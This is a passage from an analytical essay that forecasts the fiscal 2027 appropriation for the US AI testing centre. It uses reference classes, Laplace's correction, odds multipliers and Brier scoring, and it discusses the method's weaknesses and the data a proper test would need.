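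Borrowed staff are a warning sign because their home agencies can recall them. A centre can also lose its own staff to other parts of government. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in October that the administration planned to move three of the US centre's senior officials to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and to the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited the cyber director to help manage the centre. The move could give the centre influential allies, but Kratsios's office could hardly fund the centre's work, since the House Science Committee puts the office's entire budget at $8.0 million, less than the centre's.

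A single name change is weak evidence of anything, but repeated renaming, such as the US centre's three names in three years, is a worse sign. New names tend to bring new duties, which makes it harder for appropriators to compare a body's results with what it promised in its first funding request.

### Starting from a reference class

The details of a single institute can easily suggest a story in which its funding looks certain, or hopeless. Reference-class forecasting guards against this by starting with how often similar cases succeeded, and only then considering what is different about the case in question. It has four steps:

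1. Choose a class of comparable cases and define success.
2. Calculate the class's rate of success.
3. Adjust the rate for signals that the case has and most of the class lacks, or the reverse.
4. State a probability, and score it when the result is known.

The choice of reference class can matter more than any later adjustment. Governing parties at least partly kept 59% of their election pledges, while none of the eight national AI institutes compared earlier is known to have closed. The first figure includes partly kept pledges and the second measures survival, so neither is the chance that an institute will get the budget it was promised.

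Small reference classes need a correction, because even if two similar bodies failed, the next one's chance of success is not zero. One remedy, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. This turns 0 out of 2 into 1 out of 4, or 25%.

Forecasts are easiest to adjust using odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Suppose 20% of the bodies in a reference class got their funding, which is odds of 1 to 4. If the executive had requested funding for 60% of the bodies that succeeded and 20% of those that failed, a request is three times as common among successes. A request therefore triples the odds to 3 to 4, which raises the chance of success to about 43%.

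### How much will the US centre get for fiscal 2027?

Congress had not enacted the appropriation by 8 December 2026. A new stopgap bill released that day would provide full-year money for only two of the 12 regular bills, those for Congress and for military construction and veterans, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (2026). The bill that funds NIST is not one of them, so the amount for fiscal 2027 is still undecided.

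The forecast's result is the amount for the centre in the statement that accompanies the final law, counting an "up to" figure at face value. If there is no such amount, the result is the amount in NIST's spending plan. There are four possible outcomes. "About $10 million" means anything up to $13 million, including a cut. A partial rise is more than $13 million but less than $26 million. The full request is $26–30 million, which covers both NIST's $28 million and the $27 million in its budget submission. Anything above $30 million counts as more than the request.

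**Will Congress pass a regular bill?** If a continuing resolution covers the whole year, the centre will probably stay where it is. According to Trapnell, the White House wanted the next stopgap to last until 31 March, while some Democrats preferred February. By either date, a new Congress controlled by Democrats will be in office, according to the University of Washington's account of the post-election session.

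Five times since 2002, in 2003, 2007, 2011, 2019 and 2025, Congress inherited an unfinished Commerce bill just after at least one chamber had changed hands. In 2007, 2011 and 2025 it used a continuing resolution for the rest of the year. With Laplace's correction, 3 out of 5 becomes 4 out of 7, or 57%. Across all 20 fiscal years from 2007 to 2026, the same three cases and the same correction give 4 out of 22, or 18%. The narrower class is closer to the present situation but has only five cases. The midpoint of the two estimates is 38%.

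Other evidence points both ways. *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (Smith, 2026) reports that Congress passed the current stopgap unusually early, on 1 September, which suggests that its leaders had little hope of finishing on time. But the two committees' bills differ by less than 5% in total spending. The House committee's total is $77.3 billion (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*), and the Senate committee's is $81.1 billion. Congress can also move quickly once negotiators agree. The 2026 bill became law 18 days after the agreement was published, with votes of 397–28 in the House and 82–15 in the Senate (fedbudgetguy, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*). Treating these considerations as roughly equal leaves a 40% chance of a full-year continuing resolution and a 60% chance of a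 regular bill.

**If a regular bill passes, will the centre get a rise?** The starting rate comes from Anderson and Harbridge's record of small budget items, in which about 53% of yearly changes were larger than 10%. If half of those were increases, and we exclude the ones too small to take $11 million past $13 million, about 20% of years would bring a large enough rise. The multipliers in the table are the author's judgement, not measurements.

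| Evidence | Odds multiplied by | Chance of a rise |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | – | 20% |
| The president asked for $27 million | 6 | 60% |
| House bill cuts NIST's laboratories by 14% | 0.7 | 51% |
| No named line, an acting director, reports halted | 0.7 | 42% |
| Supporters in the new Congress | 1.4 | 51% |
| AI incidents since July | 1.3 | 57% |

The president's request gets by far the largest multiplier because most of the years used for the starting rate had no comparable request. It would be even larger, but Congress gave the export-control bureau only 39% of the increase requested for 2026. The multiplier for supporters is small because Democrats in Congress may like the centre's testing but distrust its closeness to the White House. The multiplier for incidents is small because the break-in at Hugging Face had not visibly brought the centre any money by early December.

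**How large would a rise be?** The author gives half of the 57% to a partial rise, a third to the full request and a sixth to more. Negotiators often settle between last year's figure and the president's request, and they would need a strong new reason to exceed the request. Under a full-year continuing resolution, the chance of a rise is 15%, because Congress could write an exception for the centre or NIST could move money to it within the research account.

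| Outcome | With a regular bill (60%) | With a full-year continuing resolution (40%) | Combined | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About $10 million | 43% | 85% | 60% | 60% |
| Partial rise | 28% | 10% | 21% | 20% |
| Full request | 19% | 4% | 13% | 15% |
| More | 10% | 1% | 6% | 5% |

The combined column shows the sum of the two chances, each multiplied by the weight above it. For a partial rise, that is 0.60 × 28% + 0.40 × 10% = 20.8%. The final column rounds this to the nearest 5%, because nobody can judge these chances more precisely.

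The average over the four outcomes is about $16 million, if we take $11 million, $18 million, $27 million and $40 million as typical amounts. This average is a bad forecast because the most likely figure is close to $10 million, and only a few much larger possibilities pull the average above that. A manager who planned hiring around $16 million would probably have to withdraw some job offers.

A full-year continuing resolution would lower the chance of a rise from 40% to about 15%, and a regular bill with no published figure yet would raise it to 57%. The forecast assumes that neither appropriations committee has given a figure for the centre. If the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* or the House committee's report contains one, that figure should outweigh every multiplier in the table,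 because negotiators usually start from the committees' numbers.

### Scoring the forecast

In 1950, the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to score probability forecasts. Each possible outcome counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the sum of the squared differences between these values and the probabilities the forecaster gave. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecaster who was certain of the wrong outcome scores 2.

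If the centre ends up with about $10 million, the forecast above scores (0.60 − 1)² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.225. If Congress grants the full request, the forecast scores 1.125. Someone who knew nothing and gave each outcome 25% would score 0.75 in either case.

The score also rewards forecasters for stating the probabilities they believe. A forecaster who believes the probabilities above and states them has an expected score of 0.575. If the same forecaster instead gave $10 million a probability of 100%, they would have a 60% chance of a perfect 0 and a 40% chance of a 2, for a worse expected score of 0.80.

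A single result can't show whether the method works, because outcomes with a 15% chance do happen. A useful test would score the same forecaster on 30 or 40 bodies and compare the average with the score from a simple rule that always predicts the same budget as last year. The adjustments are worth making only if they score better than that rule.

### Where the method is weak

There are too few cases to establish even simple rates. All eight national institutes are still open, but that would happen about one time in 20 even if each had a 31% chance of closing by now, so it doesn't rule out a closure rate that high. The forecast for the centre also depends heavily on a single case, the export-control bureau.

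Signals are also correlated. A popular body tends to have a named budget line, a permanent head and supporters on the committee, so a forecaster who multiplies the odds for each may be counting its popularity three times. In the table, the incidents since July may have attracted some of the new supporters. Without the last two multipliers, the overall chance of a rise drops from 40% to about 31%. The multiplier for the president's request matters as much. Lowering it from 6 to 3 reduces the overall chance to 30%, and raising it to 12 increases the chance to 50%. A reader who prefers a different multiplier could reasonably reach either figure.

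Commitments that fail often leave no record. Suppose governments announce 20 bodies, and six never hire anyone and disappear from every list. If ten of the other 14 get their funding, a researcher working from the lists will find a success rate of 71%, when the true rate is 50%. The bias is probably worst for bodies announced in a speech and never mentioned again, which are the ones a forecaster most needs to know about.

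Rapid AI progress is harder to correct for. Anderson and Harbridge's data end in 2002 and Lewis's in 1997, and few of the programmes they cover dealt with a subject that changed as much between a budget request and the vote on it. A worse incident than the one in July could make $28 million look trivial within weeks. Congress could respond by enlarging the centre, but it could also let the centre shrink and give the work to a defence agency or a new regulator. Faster progress therefore justifies more probability at both extremes. It also makes forecasts go out of date sooner, so a probability set in December should be reviewed by March.

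### The data that would allow a proper test

A researcher would have to list the bodies as of the day governments announced them, before anyone knew how they would turn out. Official speeches, press releases and summit declarations would be better sources than today's directories, which leave out bodies that never opened. For each body, the list should record the promised sum, period and posts, and then, for each later year, the budget request, the committees' figures, the final appropriation, actual spending and the number of filled posts. It should also date each of the nine signals, because a permanent director's arrival can't help predict a budget increase that came before it.

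AI bodies alone won't provide enough cases. A common rule of thumb in statistics is to have about ten failures for every signal in a model, so nine signals need about 90. If 40% of bodies fail, researchers would need 225 bodies to see that many failures. They could reach that number by adding cybersecurity, biosecurity, nuclear safety and climate offices from several countries since about 1990, but would then have to check whether AI bodies behave like the others. British departments' unsuccessful bids to the Treasury might be missing from the data until the archives open.

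With such a list, the researcher could estimate the weight of each signal from bodies announced before, say, 2015 and use those weights to forecast outcomes for later bodies. Comparing the Brier scores of these forecasts with those of a rule that next year's budget equals this year's would show how much the signals improve the forecasts. The same data could separate the effect of a named budget line from that of the supporters who won it, if enough bodies kept their line after losing those supporters.
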